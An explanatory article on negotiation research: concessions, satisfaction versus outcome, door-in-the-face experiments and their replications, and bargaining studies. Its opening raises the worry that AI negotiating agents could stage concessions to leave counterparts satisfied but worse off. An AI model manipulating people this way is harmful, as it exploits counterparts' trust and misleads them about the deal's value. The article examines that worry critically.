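# Concessions in Negotiation and the Gap Between Satisfaction and Outcome

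## Concessions, bargaining gains and satisfaction

In a negotiation, parties who want different things from an exchange try to settle terms that each will accept. Much of negotiation consists of concessions, which are moves from one's stated position towards the other side's, as when a seller who has asked 900 for a sofa comes down to 850. Researchers can count these moves without knowing anyone's reasons for them. In *From Overload to Convergence*, Parmar and Silpasuwanchai (2026) had 32 people negotiate a property rental with an AI landlord and logged a concession whenever a player offered an option worth less to that player than the previous offer.

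People often like a deal better when the other side has given ground to reach it, an effect that psychologists first reported from a bargaining experiment in 1972. This satisfaction is a poor guide to the terms, because a negotiator can stage a concession by taking up a position only to retreat from it. That possibility has become somewhat more pressing now that software bargains for firms. PYMNTS's *Procurement Teams Use AI to Reach Deals Humans Can’t* (2026) describes AI agents that already negotiate supplier contracts at scale. Such an agent acts for a principal, the person or firm that sent it to negotiate, and faces a counterpart, the party on the other side. The worry is that it could stage concessions that leave its counterparts content but systematically worse off. Whether the evidence supports this worry depends a good deal on what "content", "worse off" and "systematically" mean.

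A party's reservation price is the worst price at which it would still make the deal. Rowe, in *More Terms in Negotiation*, describes it as the point at which the party's best alternative becomes preferable to continuing the negotiation. The surplus is the gap between the two parties' reservation prices, and each party's share is the distance from its own reservation price to the agreed price. If the seller's minimum is above the buyer's maximum, there is no surplus, and the talks should end without a deal, which is called an impasse. Impasse also happens when a surplus exists and both sides would have gained from a deal. *Does Overconfidence Lead to Bargaining Failures?* calls this an enduring puzzle and gives asymmetric information, where one side knows something relevant that the other does not, as a prominent explanation.

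Satisfaction is how a negotiator reports feeling about the deal, usually on a scale of about seven points. Curhan, Elfenbein and Xu, in *What do people value when they negotiate?*, use the wider term subjective value, which covers a negotiator's feelings about the outcome, themselves, the process and the relationship. They treat these feelings as something people may reasonably want for their own sake. A buyer could knowingly pay a little more to a seller who behaved well without being exploited. Money and feelings still need separate scales here, because a combined score could not show a gap between satisfaction and outcome.

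### The same bicycle at two prices

Suppose a seller would accept as little as 600 for a bicycle and a buyer would pay up to 1,000, so the surplus is 400. In course A, the seller asks 760 and holds firm, and the buyer pays. In course B, the seller asks 1,100, comes down to 960, then to 870, and closes at 820. Course C starts like course B, but the seller closes at 760.

| | Course A | Course B | Course C |
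|---|---|---|---|
| Opening price | 760 | 1,100 | 1,100 |
| Agreed price | 760 | 820 | 760 |
| Amount conceded | 0 | 280 | 340 |
| Buyer's share | 240 | 180 | 240 |
| Seller's share | 160 | 220 | 160 |

The buyer in course B has seen the seller come down by 280 but is 60 worse off than in course A. The first 100 of that reduction cost the seller nothing, since this buyer would never have paid more than 1,000. The offers alone don't show whether the seller planned to come down, because a seller who hoped to get 1,100 would produce the same four numbers as one who asked for it only to lower the price later.

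The buyer would not be misled by this if they knew the seller's reservation price. Sellers have good reason to hide it, since one who admitted to a minimum of 600 would soon be offered 600. Yang and Nyarko (2026), in *LLM Information Fiduciaries Improve Negotiation Outcomes*, summarise the standard theoretical result that both sides in price bargaining have an incentive to make offers that differ from their reservation prices. Buyers understate what the item is worth to them, and sellers overstate what it is worth to them. A buyer who pays 820 therefore knows that the deal is worth 180 to them, but not whether 180 is nearly the whole surplus or less than half of it.

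Curhan and colleagues point out that outside a classroom exercise, negotiators rarely learn, even later, what the other side would have accepted or what their peers would have got in the same position, and feelings of success are often their only feedback. They therefore go by signs such as how the price compares with what they expected or how hard the other side fought. *Did You Really Get a Great Deal?*, from Harvard's Program on Negotiation, retells a story about Jill, who would accept 2,300 for her used car and sells it for 2,450. Judging by "the fuss he was making", she guesses that the buyer would have stopped at 2,500 and concludes that she took 150 of a possible 200.

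Concessions are among the most persuasive of these signs, and skilled negotiators shape them deliberately. *Making Concessions in Negotiation*, from Harvard's Program on Negotiation, advises starting with the largest concession and making each later one smaller, which signals that the limit is near. The concessions in course B shrink this way, from 140 to 90 to 50. A buyer who trusts the pattern might put the seller's minimum at about 800. The buyer would then believe that the whole surplus was 200 and that they had captured 90 per cent of it, when they had actually captured 45 per cent.

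People make this kind of error even when nobody is trying to mislead them. Richard Larrick and George Wu, in *Claiming a large slice of a small pie* (2007), ran three experiments on bargaining over a single price and found that negotiators consistently underestimated the surplus and so overestimated their share of it. According to Medical Xpress' *Most People Don't Bargain as Well as They Think They Do* (2007), groups of 156 to 266 business students haggled for 45 minutes over the price of motorcycle parts and believed afterwards that they had taken, on average, between 56 and 72 per cent of the surplus. The true average was 50 per cent, because two people were dividing one sum. In the third experiment, the error persisted even though the researchers paid for accurate guesses about the other side's limit. These experiments measured beliefs about shares, not satisfaction, but they show how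 easily a buyer who wants to feel pleased with 820 can do so.

### Reversal, same-terms effect and insensitivity

Negotiators are often more satisfied when they get better terms. In Yang and Nyarko's experiment, pairs of people negotiated the sale of a web domain. For some pairs, a language model then proposed improvements to the finished deal, which took effect only if both sides accepted. The pairs accepted 87 per cent of the proposals, and people in this group rated their final agreement 0.74 points higher on a seven-point scale than people who had no help. Claims that satisfaction and outcome diverge can mean any of three things, which writers on negotiation easily confuse.

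A *reversal* is a result in which people are more satisfied with objectively worse terms, as when buyers in course B are happier than buyers in course A. To show a reversal, a study must record both the agreed terms and people's satisfaction, and find that the two rank the groups in opposite orders. It also needs the reservation prices, which experimenters normally assign. Without those, a high price might only mean that the buyers in one group wanted the bicycle more. The study must also assign buyers to sellers at random, because otherwise the people who provoke long haggling may simply be people who enjoy it.

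In *Win-win in distributive negotiations*, Schaerer, Schweinsberg and colleagues (2019) asked 444 MBA students to play the seller of a flat with a reservation price of 380,000, and gave them all the same offer of 450,000. Sellers told to concentrate on their reservation price were more satisfied with the offer than a control group, but made lower counteroffers, averaging about 510,000 against 521,000. Lower counteroffers usually lead to lower final prices, but nobody in this experiment agreed a final price, so it does not show that the more satisfied sellers would have got worse deals.

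A *same-terms effect* is greater satisfaction with identical terms. In the example, it means that buyers in course C are happier than buyers in course A, although both pay 760. A study of this effect must hold the terms fixed and vary only how the parties reach them or what people know about them. Novemsky and Schweitzer (2004) give a clear example of this design in *What makes negotiators happy?* They asked 265 people at a railway station to imagine buying an old coin for 80 dollars when they would have paid up to 110. The price and the 30-dollar gain stayed the same, but participants received different information about the seller's limit and the price a friend had paid for a similar coin. Average satisfaction ranged from 3.10 to 7.31 on a nine-point scale. Neither side loses in this scenario, and a seller who produced such an effect through concessions would gain goodwill without charging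 more.

*Insensitivity* is a result in which people who get worse terms are no less satisfied. For example, buyers who pay 820 are about as content as buyers who pay 760, because they know what they paid but have no sense that 760 was available. Showing this requires real variation in the terms and enough participants to rule out a link of any appreciable size, since a small sample can miss a difference that exists. In another study, Novemsky and Schweitzer had business students bargain over a used truck, and the final prices ranged from 3,600 to 5,800 dollars. Price accounted for under 1 per cent of the variation in buyers' satisfaction and about 6 per cent in sellers'. The result for buyers is striking, but there were only about seventy of them, so price could still have had a modest effect. For sellers, the link was weak but detectable.

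The three findings are connected, and a little arithmetic shows how. Let S stand for the average satisfaction of buyers in each course. Then

S(B) − S(A) = [S(C) − S(A)] + [S(B) − S(C)].

The first bracket is the same-terms effect, the increase in satisfaction from seeing concessions when the final price is still 760. The second is the change in satisfaction when the seller concedes less and the final price is 60 higher. Suppose that buyers' satisfaction averages 5.0 in course A, 5.6 in course C and 5.3 in course B. The concessions add 0.6 and the higher price subtracts 0.3, so buyers are 0.3 more satisfied with the worse deal, which is a reversal. If course B instead averaged 5.0, a study that compared only A with B would report that buyers were insensitive to the price, even though the extra 60 lowered their satisfaction by 0.6 and the concessions offset the drop. Without a condition like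 course C, a study cannot show whether buyers did not mind the higher price or the concessions made up for it.

The distinction matters for the worry about AI agents. If satisfaction is merely insensitive to the outcome, a counterpart can end up content and worse off. A reversal would be worse, because the agent would gain goodwill by taking more. A same-terms effect alone does not show any loss, and becomes evidence of one only if something else shows that staged concessions also move the price.

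### Worse off than what

The bicycle buyer in course B can be better or worse off, depending on what course B is compared with.

The buyer gains 180 compared with no deal. Almost all voluntary bargains pass the test of being better than no deal, but in the truck exercise at least one buyer agreed to pay 5,800 dollars when another truck was available for 5,500. Philosophers who write on exploitation have long regarded the test as too easy to pass. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Exploitation* (2001) discusses a hiker, lost in the desert, who pays 1,000 dollars for a bottle of water. The purchase leaves the hiker better off than no transaction would, but worse off than a fair one would.

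An equal split of the surplus would put the bicycle at 800, so the buyer in course B pays 20 more than that. John Nash's bargaining solution, the price at which the product of the two gains is largest, is also 800 if each side values every unit of money the same (200 × 200 is 40,000, against 39,600 at 820 and 38,400 at 760). By this standard course B is the more even deal, and the seller in course A has more cause to complain. Equal division is also a flawed test of fairness. If the hiker's life is worth a million dollars to the hiker, then nearly all the surplus from the water goes to the hiker, and the test absurdly makes the water-seller the injured party. Reservation prices also reflect people's misfortunes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a traveller who, after a burglary, will take 100 dollars for a phone that might fetch 1,000 with more time to sell it. Splitting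 the difference with a buyer whose limit is 200 gives a price of 150, which divides the surplus equally but is hardly fair.

The remaining baseline is the deal that a firm but fair offer would have produced. If that offer is 760, the buyer in course B has lost 60 by paying 820. This comparison bears most directly on staged concessions because it isolates the effect of the staging. It is also the hardest to make, because nobody in a real sale observes the course that the seller did not take. An experimenter can supply the baseline with a control group, but then has to defend the choice of firm offer. If the seller had held out at 840, the same price of 820 would count as a saving of 20.

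### What "systematically" adds

One buyer overpaying by 60 is not unusual, because bargained prices are spread across the whole surplus and some people always get a poor deal. An agent leaves its counterparts *systematically* worse off when its tactic lowers their results over many negotiations by an amount that luck does not cancel out.

Such a claim requires a total that includes the talks that failed. If every buyer in course B completes the purchase, the seller gains 60 more per sale than in course A. But some buyers will leave when they hear 1,100. If a fraction *q* of them leave, the seller's average gain is 220 × (1 − *q*), which stays above the 160 of course A as long as fewer than about 27 per cent leave. Buyers do worse than in course A at any value of *q*. If one in ten leaves, their average gain is 162 instead of 240. Satisfaction scores can miss the loss from failed talks because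 people who never reached an agreement have none to rate. In Yang and Nyarko's experiment, 319 of the 344 people who negotiated had an agreement to rate.

"Systematically" also need not mean "in most cases". Xie (2026), in *When Pricing Agents Meet Buying Agents*, cites a field experiment in which Dubé and Misra estimated the effect of personalised prices. They estimated that more than 60 per cent of customers would pay less than under the best single price, but that customers' combined gain would fall by 23 per cent because the minority who paid more would lose so much. Counting winners and losers would make that policy look generous. An agent that conceded freely to some counterparts and very little to others could produce the same pattern.

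Research on misjudged shares suggests that experience may not correct a one-sided pattern. *Claiming a large slice of a small pie* attributes the error to asymmetric disconfirmation. A buyer who underestimates the seller's minimum will make an offer, be refused, and learn from it. If the buyer overestimates the minimum, the seller will accept an offer that is too high and the buyer won't discover the mistake. The buyer who paid 820 therefore has no reason to open lower in the next sale.

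## Experiments on a large request followed by a smaller one

In the simplest staged concession, someone asks for a large favour, expects a refusal, and then, without haggling, asks for the smaller favour they wanted all along. Psychologists call this the door-in-the-face technique, after the door that the asker expects people to slam. Researchers write both requests in advance, so the concession in these experiments is known to be planned, whereas the offers in course B could not show whether the bicycle seller had planned to lower the price.

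Robert Cialdini and colleagues introduced the technique in *Reciprocal concessions procedure for inducing compliance* (1975). They started from the norm of reciprocity, the obligation to repay what others give, which the sociologist Alvin Gouldner set out in 1960. They argued that the norm covers concessions as well as gifts and favours, and stated the rule as "You should make concessions to those who make concessions to you." They drew part of their support from research on bargaining, including Benton, Kelley and Liebling's 1972 experiment on concessions and satisfaction.

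A bargainer can choose how far to follow this rule. When the bicycle seller drops the price by 90, the buyer can raise their offer by 90, or by only 20, and still not buy. Someone asked for a favour can only say yes or no, so once they have refused a large favour and the asker has requested a smaller one, the only concession they can make in return is to say yes. Miller, Seligman and colleagues (1976), in *Perceptual contrast versus reciprocal concession as mediators of induced compliance*, illustrate this with a recurring scene from the comic strip *Blondie*. Blondie comes home with a new hat, dress and shoes, her husband Dagwood tells her to return everything, and she pleads to keep just the hat. Dagwood relents, satisfied that the dress and shoes are going back, although the hat was all she wanted.

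### Three experiments and a replication

Cialdini's team approached students walking alone on the campus of Arizona State University and asked them to take a group of young delinquents to the zoo for two hours. The team first asked some of the students to work unpaid at a juvenile detention centre for two hours a week over at least two years, which almost all of them refused. Others heard only the zoo request. Each experiment had another control group, designed to rule out a different rival explanation.

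| | Agreed after refusing the two-year post | Agreed in the further control group | Agreed when asked only about the zoo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1 | 50% | 25% (heard both requests together) | 16.7% |
| Experiment 2 | about 55% | 10.5% (a different person made the second request) | 31.5% |
| Experiment 3 | 54.1% | 33.3% (the first request was no larger) | 33.3% |

Experiment 1 used a control group to test perceptual contrast, the idea that a two-hour commitment seems trivial next to a two-year one. These students heard about both commitments at once and could choose either, so they could compare the two, but the requester never retreated from the larger to the smaller. Only a quarter agreed to the zoo trip.

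Experiment 2 tested whether refusing a large favour makes people readier to help with the next request, whoever makes it. When a different person made the zoo request, 10.5 per cent agreed, fewer than with no earlier request, though not significantly so. This fits the reciprocity account, since the second person had conceded nothing. It is weaker evidence against explanations in which people want to make amends to the particular person they have just refused.

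Asking twice might also work simply because the asker persists. Experiment 3 tested this by starting with a favour of about the same size as the zoo trip, and people were no more likely to agree to the trip than when it was the only request.

Experiment 3 gives weaker support for the technique than its percentages suggest. The difference was only marginally significant (p = .091). If the technique had no effect, chance would still produce a gap at least this wide about 9% of the time, and psychologists usually require less than 5%. The groups were also small, with roughly twenty people each, and agreement to the zoo request on its own doubled between Experiments 1 and 3 although the request had not changed. Terrier, Joule and Marfaing, in *Requester's Acceptance and Non-Acceptance of the Refusal of the Initial Request*, describe the technique as tripling the number of students who agreed,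 but this was true only of Experiment 1. In Experiment 3 the ratio was about 1.6.

No one repeated the study directly for 45 years. In *Does social psychology persist over half a century?*, Genschow, Westfal and colleagues (2021) repeated Experiment 3 with the same requests on the University of Cologne campus. They calculated that they needed 395 participants and recruited 410, of whom 317 were women. Of those who refused the two-year post, 51.3 per cent agreed to the zoo trip, compared with 37.9 per cent of those who heard only the zoo request and 29.6 per cent of those who first heard a request of similar size. The difference between 51.3 and 37.9 per cent was statistically significant (p = .034). Like Cialdini's team, they left out the few people who accepted the two-year post. Those people would presumably have agreed to two hours as well, so leaving them out probably understates the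 effect a little.

FORRT's replication atlas entry, *Reciprocal concessions procedure for inducing compliance*, lists the Cologne study as the only one of its kind. Nobody appears to have directly repeated Experiments 1 and 2, whose control groups did the most to distinguish reciprocity from other explanations.

### How many more people say yes

The 13-point gap in Cologne is a better guide to the usual size of the effect than the 33 points in Experiment 1. In 2012 Thomas Feeley and co-authors pooled the first 35 years of experiments. Across 78 comparisons, the correlation between using the technique and getting a yes was r = .126. Across the 39 comparisons that recorded whether people did what they had agreed to do, it was .052 and not significant. A non-significant average does not rule out a small effect, so University at Buffalo's *Famous 'Door-In-The-Face' Persuasion Strategy Results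 in Verbal, But Not Behavioral Compliance* (2012) goes too far in presenting this as evidence that the technique fails to get people to follow through.

Later experiments suggest that people are more likely to comply with a request after refusing a larger one. *50-Year review of the Door-in-the-Face message strategy* (2025) covers 89 comparisons of whether people said yes and 53 of what they did. The correlation was .14 for saying yes and .08 for behaviour, both significant. Over the decades, the effect on saying yes had stayed about the same, while the effect on behaviour had grown.

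These correlations are easier to judge as percentage points. If the two groups are the same size, then

d = 2r√(m(1 − m)),

where d is the difference between the groups' rates of agreement and m is the average of the two rates. When m is one half, the square root is also one half and d simply equals r. The 2012 figures then amount to 12.6 points for saying yes and 5.2 for doing it, and the figures from the 50-year review to 14 and 8. An r of .14 would mean, for example, that agreement rises from 43 to 57 per cent. If people rarely agree and m is only 10 per cent, the same four correlations amount to 7.6, 3.1, 8.4 and 4.8 points. By the same formula, the Cologne result corresponds to an r of about .13, almost exactly the average in the literature.

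The averages of 14 and 8 points come partly from different experiments, so the drop between them doesn't mean that nearly half of the people won over by the technique later back out. In Miller and colleagues' telephone experiment, 11 of the 13 people who had agreed after a large request kept their appointment, compared with 3 of the 6 who had agreed after hearing only the small request. These numbers are far too small to settle the matter, but nothing in them suggests that people felt tricked and changed their minds.

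A difference of 5 or 8 points hardly matters to one person asking one favour. It would matter to a firm whose software made the same request thousands of times, if the average applied to the people it dealt with. But the effect varies a good deal around these averages. The 50-year review found larger effects on what people said when the participants were students and when few people would have agreed anyway. Dillard, Hunter and Burgoon (1984), in *Sequential-Request Persuasive Strategies*, had already concluded that the effect was small even under the best conditions (r = .15) and that it needed a short delay between the requests and a cause that benefits others.

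The technique sometimes reduces agreement. University of Texas at Austin's *Popular Door in the Face Persuasion Strategy Can Sometimes Backfire, Study Shows* (2013) describes experiments by Erin Burgoon and colleagues that compared people thinking abstractly with people thinking concretely. For the concrete thinkers, the technique worked no better than asking outright. The abstract thinkers were less likely to agree to the small request after refusing an extreme one. Most people in both groups agreed when asked outright, which left the technique little room to increase agreement.

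### Reciprocity and its rivals

The competing explanations for the technique differ on whether it should work in bargaining at all, so it matters which is right. Miller and colleagues challenged the reciprocity account a year after Cialdini's team proposed it. They pointed out that a concession has two parts, a sacrifice by the person who makes it and a lighter burden on the person who receives it. The two usually occur together, but an experimental script can separate them.

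Callers telephoned 77 students and asked for volunteers for a mental health programme. In the standard version, they asked for two hours a week over two years and then for a single two-hour session. In two other versions, both requests were for two hours. In one, callers said the second job was less useful to them, so they offered a sacrifice that saved the student nothing. In the other, they said the second job was easier to do but mattered just as much to them, so the student was offered a saving and the caller gave up nothing. A control group heard a single request.

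| What the caller offered | Students | Agreed by telephone | Kept the appointment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sacrifice and lower cost | 17 | 76.5% | 64.7% |
| Lower cost only | 19 | 78.9% | 57.9% |
| Sacrifice only | 20 | 40.0% | 25.0% |
| Single request | 21 | 28.6% | 14.3% |

The sacrifice alone did not raise agreement significantly above the control group's level, while the lower cost alone worked as well as the full technique. Miller and colleagues concluded that people compare the small request with the large one, which makes the small one seem less costly. If that is right, the bicycle seller does not need to look reluctant. An opening price of 1,100 would make 820 attractive even to a buyer who knew that the seller had given up nothing of value.

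However, the groups were small, and the scripts differed in more than the two intended ways. A caller who says that a job is less useful to him gives students a poor reason to take it. Students who heard that the second job was easier also received information that the control group did not. And if contrast were enough, the students in Experiment 1 who heard both requests together should have agreed more readily than they did. Miller and colleagues acknowledged this problem and suggested that contrast may work only after a person has considered and refused the large request, and only when the same requester makes both requests. With those conditions added, contrast predicts nearly the same results as reciprocity, so the original experiments cannot show which explanation is correct.

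If people were reciprocating concessions, larger concessions should produce more agreement. Terrier and colleagues cite a 1986 meta-analysis by Fern, Monroe and Avila as evidence that they do not, and count this against the reciprocity account. *Is the Door-in-the-Face a Concession?* (Feeley, Fico and colleagues, 2017) contradicts that finding. It compared experiments according to how far the asker reduced the request. In 25 comparisons where the reduction could be expressed as a percentage, its correlation with the size of the effect was .35. In two further sets of 12 and 9 comparisons, where raters judged the size of the concession, the correlations were .55 and .68. Feeley's team could not repeat the 1986 analysis because that paper did not explain how concessions were classified as small or large.

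The size of the concession therefore probably makes a difference. A very small concession may even reduce agreement, since Even-Chen, Yinon and Bizman (1978) found less agreement after one than after the target request alone. But the newer correlations come from a few experiments that differed in many other ways, and they do not show that reciprocity is the cause, because a larger first request makes the concession look more generous and also makes the second request look smaller by comparison.

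Other psychologists think the refusal matters more than the retreat. O'Keefe and Figgé (1997) proposed that people feel guilty about turning down a worthy cause and relieve the guilt by agreeing to the smaller request. In the social-responsibility explanation, refusing makes people aware that they have broken a rule about helping those in need. Pendleton and Batson (1979) argued that people agree because they do not want the asker to think them callous, an explanation known as self-presentation.

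Guilt has a strong enough effect on compliance that it could explain the door-in-the-face effect. Boster, Cruz and colleagues (2016) combined 47 results in *A Meta-Analytic Review of the Effect of Guilt on Compliance* and found an average correlation of .26 between induced guilt and compliance, about twice the figure for door-in-the-face. But this doesn't show that refusing the large request makes people feel guilty. Few students probably feel guilty about declining two years of unpaid work for a stranger.

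Terrier and colleagues tested the role of the refusal by changing what the asker said about it. An experimenter collecting for a French charity asked 168 female students to help on one Saturday. She first asked some of them to help every weekend for at least a year. With the standard script, 52.4 per cent of these students agreed to the Saturday, compared with 28.6 per cent of those who heard only the Saturday request. When the experimenter said beforehand that she understood why some people could not accept, 31.0 per cent agreed, so the effect almost disappeared. When she said that she found a refusal hard to understand, 73.8 per cent agreed.

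The asker came down by the same amount in all three versions, so a feeling of owing something in return for a concession cannot explain the differences in compliance. Social responsibility alone cannot explain them either, because the people in need needed help just as much when the experimenter was understanding. Guilt and self-presentation both fit the results. Pressure could also explain the high figure, since telling people that you can't understand their refusal makes it harder for them to refuse again. To separate pressure from guilt or self-presentation, the experiment would have needed a group that heard the reproach and then only the Saturday request.

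Researchers have not settled on an explanation. Feeley and co-authors judged in 2012 that social responsibility best accounted for the pattern of results, but Feeley's 2017 paper supported reciprocal concessions. Tusing and Dillard (2000) found that people tend to see the situation as helping, not bargaining. If they are right, the technique may have little effect in a sale, because a buyer who refuses to pay 1,100 for a bicycle has let nobody down and has no guilt to relieve. Consistent with this, Terrier and colleagues note that the effect tends to weaken when the request serves the asker's personal interests. Contrast and reciprocity should both apply to prices, though reciprocity would depend on the buyer believing the concession is real.

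### From favours to sales

None of these experiments measured whether people were pleased to have said yes. A person could agree to the zoo trip gladly, or resentfully to escape an awkward conversation, and the data would look the same. So although the design resembles the comparison between courses A and C in the bicycle example, the results show neither a reversal nor a same-terms effect.

It is just as hard to say whether anyone lost. The experiment did not assign the students a reservation price for an afternoon with young delinquents, and some of them may have enjoyed it. The technique gets more people to agree to a fixed request. An agent that wanted to leave its counterparts worse off would have to use that advantage to get a higher price. To test for this, an experimenter would have to make the second request more demanding than the one the control group hears.

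In an article for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, Oliver Genschow wrote that fundraisers and salespeople who use the technique "are using sound science to manipulate you". The Cologne experiment involved no sale, so it supports his claim for fundraisers at most.

Claus Ebster and Barbara Neumayr (2008) tested a large request followed by a smaller one in cheese sales. According to Coglode's *Door In The Face*, sellers at a cheese counter in the mountains offered 375 passing hikers a large piece of cheese. After the hikers refused, the sellers offered a piece half the size at half the price. Some sellers also said aloud that the large piece had been too big, to make the concession more obvious.

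This setting is closer to commerce, but the seller conceded on quantity rather than price. The second offer was half the cheese for half the money, so hikers who accepted it paid the same price per gram as in the first offer. They might have regretted buying cheese they did not need, but they had not lost any of the surplus to an inflated opening price.

Wong and Howard (2018), in *Think twice before using door-in-the-face tactics in repeated negotiation*, used a setting closer to real bargaining and examined what happens when the other side notices the tactic. They ran one experiment with university students in Hong Kong and another with experienced negotiators in Britain. In the student experiment, according to *The Door in the Face Technique* from Harvard's Program on Negotiation, 180 people played buyers and sellers. Some buyers were told to ask for the lowest possible price on a display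 screen and, if the seller refused, to make a more moderate request immediately. The same pairs then negotiated over a microchip.

Sellers who had spotted the tactic opened the second negotiation with tougher demands and got better results than sellers who had not. They also trusted the buyer less and more often chose a new partner for a later joint project. In the British experiment too, people who detected the tactic found their counterparts less trustworthy. Some of the sellers had received a lesson on such tactics between the two negotiations, but those who noticed the tactic were still not a random selection, and people who are quick to spot a tactic may also be better at bargaining. The loss of trust fits the reciprocity account, since people who recognise a retreat as staged no longer see it as a favour to return. It also suggests that any gain from staging a retreat may last only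 until the counterpart finds out, which is a serious drawback for a buyer who needs the same supplier again.

### When a robot makes the requests

If people return concessions because they feel obliged to another person, a concession from a machine might not work. *Would You Help Me Voluntarily for the Next Two Years?* (Büttner, Gutzmann and colleagues, 2023) describes a test of the technique with a humanoid robot in a pedestrian zone in Goslar, Germany. The team knew of no earlier test with a robot. Two researchers invited passers-by to talk to the robot and then moved out of earshot. The robot asked some passers-by to spend two hours a week for two years helping international students get to know German culture. If they said no, it asked them to help at one two-hour event. It asked the others only about the single event.

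Of the 53 people who heard the large request, 13 accepted it. That is about a quarter, compared with a high of about 8 per cent in Cialdini's experiments. Of the 40 who refused, nine (22.5 per cent) agreed to the single event. In the control group, 25 of 49 people (51 per cent) agreed.

By the usual count, which leaves out everyone who accepts the large request, the technique made people much less likely to agree to the smaller one. Büttner and colleagues reject that reading because the count excludes a quarter of the group, probably the most willing quarter. They prefer to count everyone who agreed to either request, which gives 41.5 per cent for the technique against 51 per cent for the control group, a difference that was not significant (p = .34). Because the sample was small, the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 29 points below the control group to 10 points above it.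 The data are compatible with a modest benefit but hard to reconcile with one as large as in Cologne.

The experiment cannot show that the robot was the reason, because no human made the same requests in Goslar for comparison, and helping foreign students is a more appealing job than working in a detention centre. Several participants said afterwards that they had only wanted to test the speech recognition, so they had answered yes or no arbitrarily and did not expect to be held to their answer. The robot used no AI and recited prepared sentences in response to "yes" and "no", so it could not adapt a request to the person or explain why it was asking for less.

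Other experiments give some reason to expect people to reciprocate with machines. Büttner and colleagues cite a study by B. J. Fogg in which 76 people worked with either a more helpful or a less helpful computer agent. Those with the more helpful one were more willing to spend time on a task for it afterwards. Sandoval and colleagues found no significant difference between people's reciprocity towards robots and towards humans in simple economic games. But in another of their experiments, a robot that offered people money for a small favour got less help from them later than one that asked for the favour without payment. Lee and Liang (2019) found a strong effect when a robot used the opposite technique, foot-in-the-door, which starts with a small request and moves up to a larger one. Psychologists usually explain its effect by people's wish to act consistently with having agreed to the first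 request. The technique involves no concession, so it could work on someone who felt no obligation to a machine.

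## Bargaining experiments with an opponent who gives ground

Experiments on refused requests record who says yes, but not how people feel about it afterwards. Benton, Kelley and Liebling (1972) had already measured that feeling in *Effects of extremity of offers and concession rate on the outcomes of bargaining*, using a task in which people could make counteroffers. Each of their 278 undergraduates had to agree with an opponent on how to divide a sum of money. The two sides could exchange only proposed divisions, and there was no obvious or fair split to settle on. If they failed to agree, neither side got anything.

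The opponent followed one of three scripts. In the first, it demanded the largest possible share and never lowered its demand. In the second, it held firm at a "minimum-win" share, which apparently put it only just ahead. In the third, it opened with the largest possible share and, as long as the student kept refusing, slowly came down to the minimum-win level. The second script resembles the firm bicycle seller in course A, and the third resembles the seller in courses B and C. Benton and colleagues also varied whether the student, the opponent or both had complete information.

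The opponent that gave ground made more money than either of the firm ones, and students who faced it felt more responsible for the outcome and more satisfied with it. The high opening had a drawback, since students answered extreme demands with more extreme offers of their own. Time pressure shifted students' offers sharply towards divisions that left them with the smaller share.

### More deals or worse deals

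We can't tell from the opponent's earnings whether this was a reversal, in which students were happier with worse terms, because both sides earn more when more pairs agree. Suppose the sum is $10 and the minimum-win share is $5.50. The figures below are invented, but each version of the retreat fits what Benton and colleagues found about the opponent's earnings.

| Opponent | Pairs that agree | Opponent's average | Student's average | Student's share in a deal |
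|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holds at 5.50 | 50% | 2.75 | 2.25 | 4.50 |
| Retreats, and all deals close at 5.50 | 80% | 4.40 | 3.60 | 4.50 |
| Retreats, and deals close at 6.00 on average | 80% | 4.80 | 3.20 | 4.00 |

If every deal closes at 5.50, the students lose nothing from the retreat, and many who would have left with nothing get a deal. If some students settle early, those with a deal get 50 cents less than the firm opponent would have given them, although the average student still gains. Whether the retreat helps the students also depends on how often the firm opponent reaches a deal. If 80 per cent of pairs had reached a deal with the firm opponent too, its students would have averaged 3.60, which is 40 cents more than the students in the bottom row. The retreating opponent would still have earned the most.

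Under the scripts, the retreating opponent never asked for less than the minimum-win share, so a student who made a deal with it could not get better terms than one who accepted the firm minimum-win demand. If students with a deal were more satisfied after a retreat, that would be at least a same-terms effect, and a reversal if some had settled early. But failed talks can also lower average satisfaction. If students with a deal rated their satisfaction at 6 and students without one at 2, whatever the opponent did, the agreement rates in the table would give an average of 4.0 for the firm opponent and 5.2 for the retreating one, even though no student in this example cares about concessions.

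The 1972 experiment is therefore compatible with a reversal but does not establish one. Establishing one would require comparing the two opponents on both the earnings and the satisfaction of the students who reached agreement.

Other research makes it plausible that the firm opponents simply lost deals. Samuel Komorita and Arline Brenner found in 1968 that a bargainer who opens at a fair price and refuses to move is unlikely to get that price. Mac Murray and Lawler cite Benton and colleagues and a 1974 study by Hamner for the finding that toughness can end in no agreement. In *A Deep Dive Into Distributive Concession Making and the Likelihood of Impasses*, Mertes, Kunz and Hüffmeier (2023) list weaknesses of such experiments to explain why they ran a new one. Hamner's experiment and a similar one had only 16 to 24 people in each condition, and the bargainers only exchanged numbers. The second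 criticism also applies to Benton's task.

Mertes and colleagues had 173 people play the buyer of a factory in an online chat. The experimenter played the seller, following a script that included both prices and arguments. The buyer could pay up to 30 million euros and the seller could accept as little as 12 million, which left ample room for a deal. Over six rounds, the seller either matched the buyer's concessions or conceded only a quarter as much. In two further conditions, the seller conceded the same total amount but followed the norm of reciprocity in one and broke it in the other.

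Stingy concessions led to more failed talks because buyers lost value, rather than because the norm of reciprocity was broken. Buyers became angry and decided that the seller was unwilling to reach a deal, and these reactions partly accounted for the failures. These results do not fit well with the idea that a concession works mainly because people feel bound to return it. However, every seller in the experiment opened at 31 million, so a larger concession always meant a better offer. The experiment did not test how buyers react to a large concession from an inflated opening price.

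### Taking credit for the other side's retreat

Students in Benton's experiment felt responsible for the outcome, which suggests that an opponent's retreat might please people partly because they think they caused it. Holding out did improve the offer, since the opponent came down only while the student refused. But the script fixed in advance how far the opponent would retreat.

Kwon and Weingart (2004), in *Unilateral concessions from the other party*, varied whether the other party conceded immediately, gradually or after a delay, and whether that party explained the concession by the negotiator's skill or by outside constraints. In the first study, which used a written scenario, the timing affected how satisfied participants were with the other party and with the outcome, and how much they thought the object was worth. The explanation affected what they believed had caused the concession,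 though how it did so depended on the timing. Those beliefs in turn affected satisfaction.

Only some of these results appeared again in the second study, in which people played out a negotiation. That is a reason for caution about all of them, because people reading a scenario have only the other party's behaviour to attend to, while people who are negotiating must also think about their own next offer.

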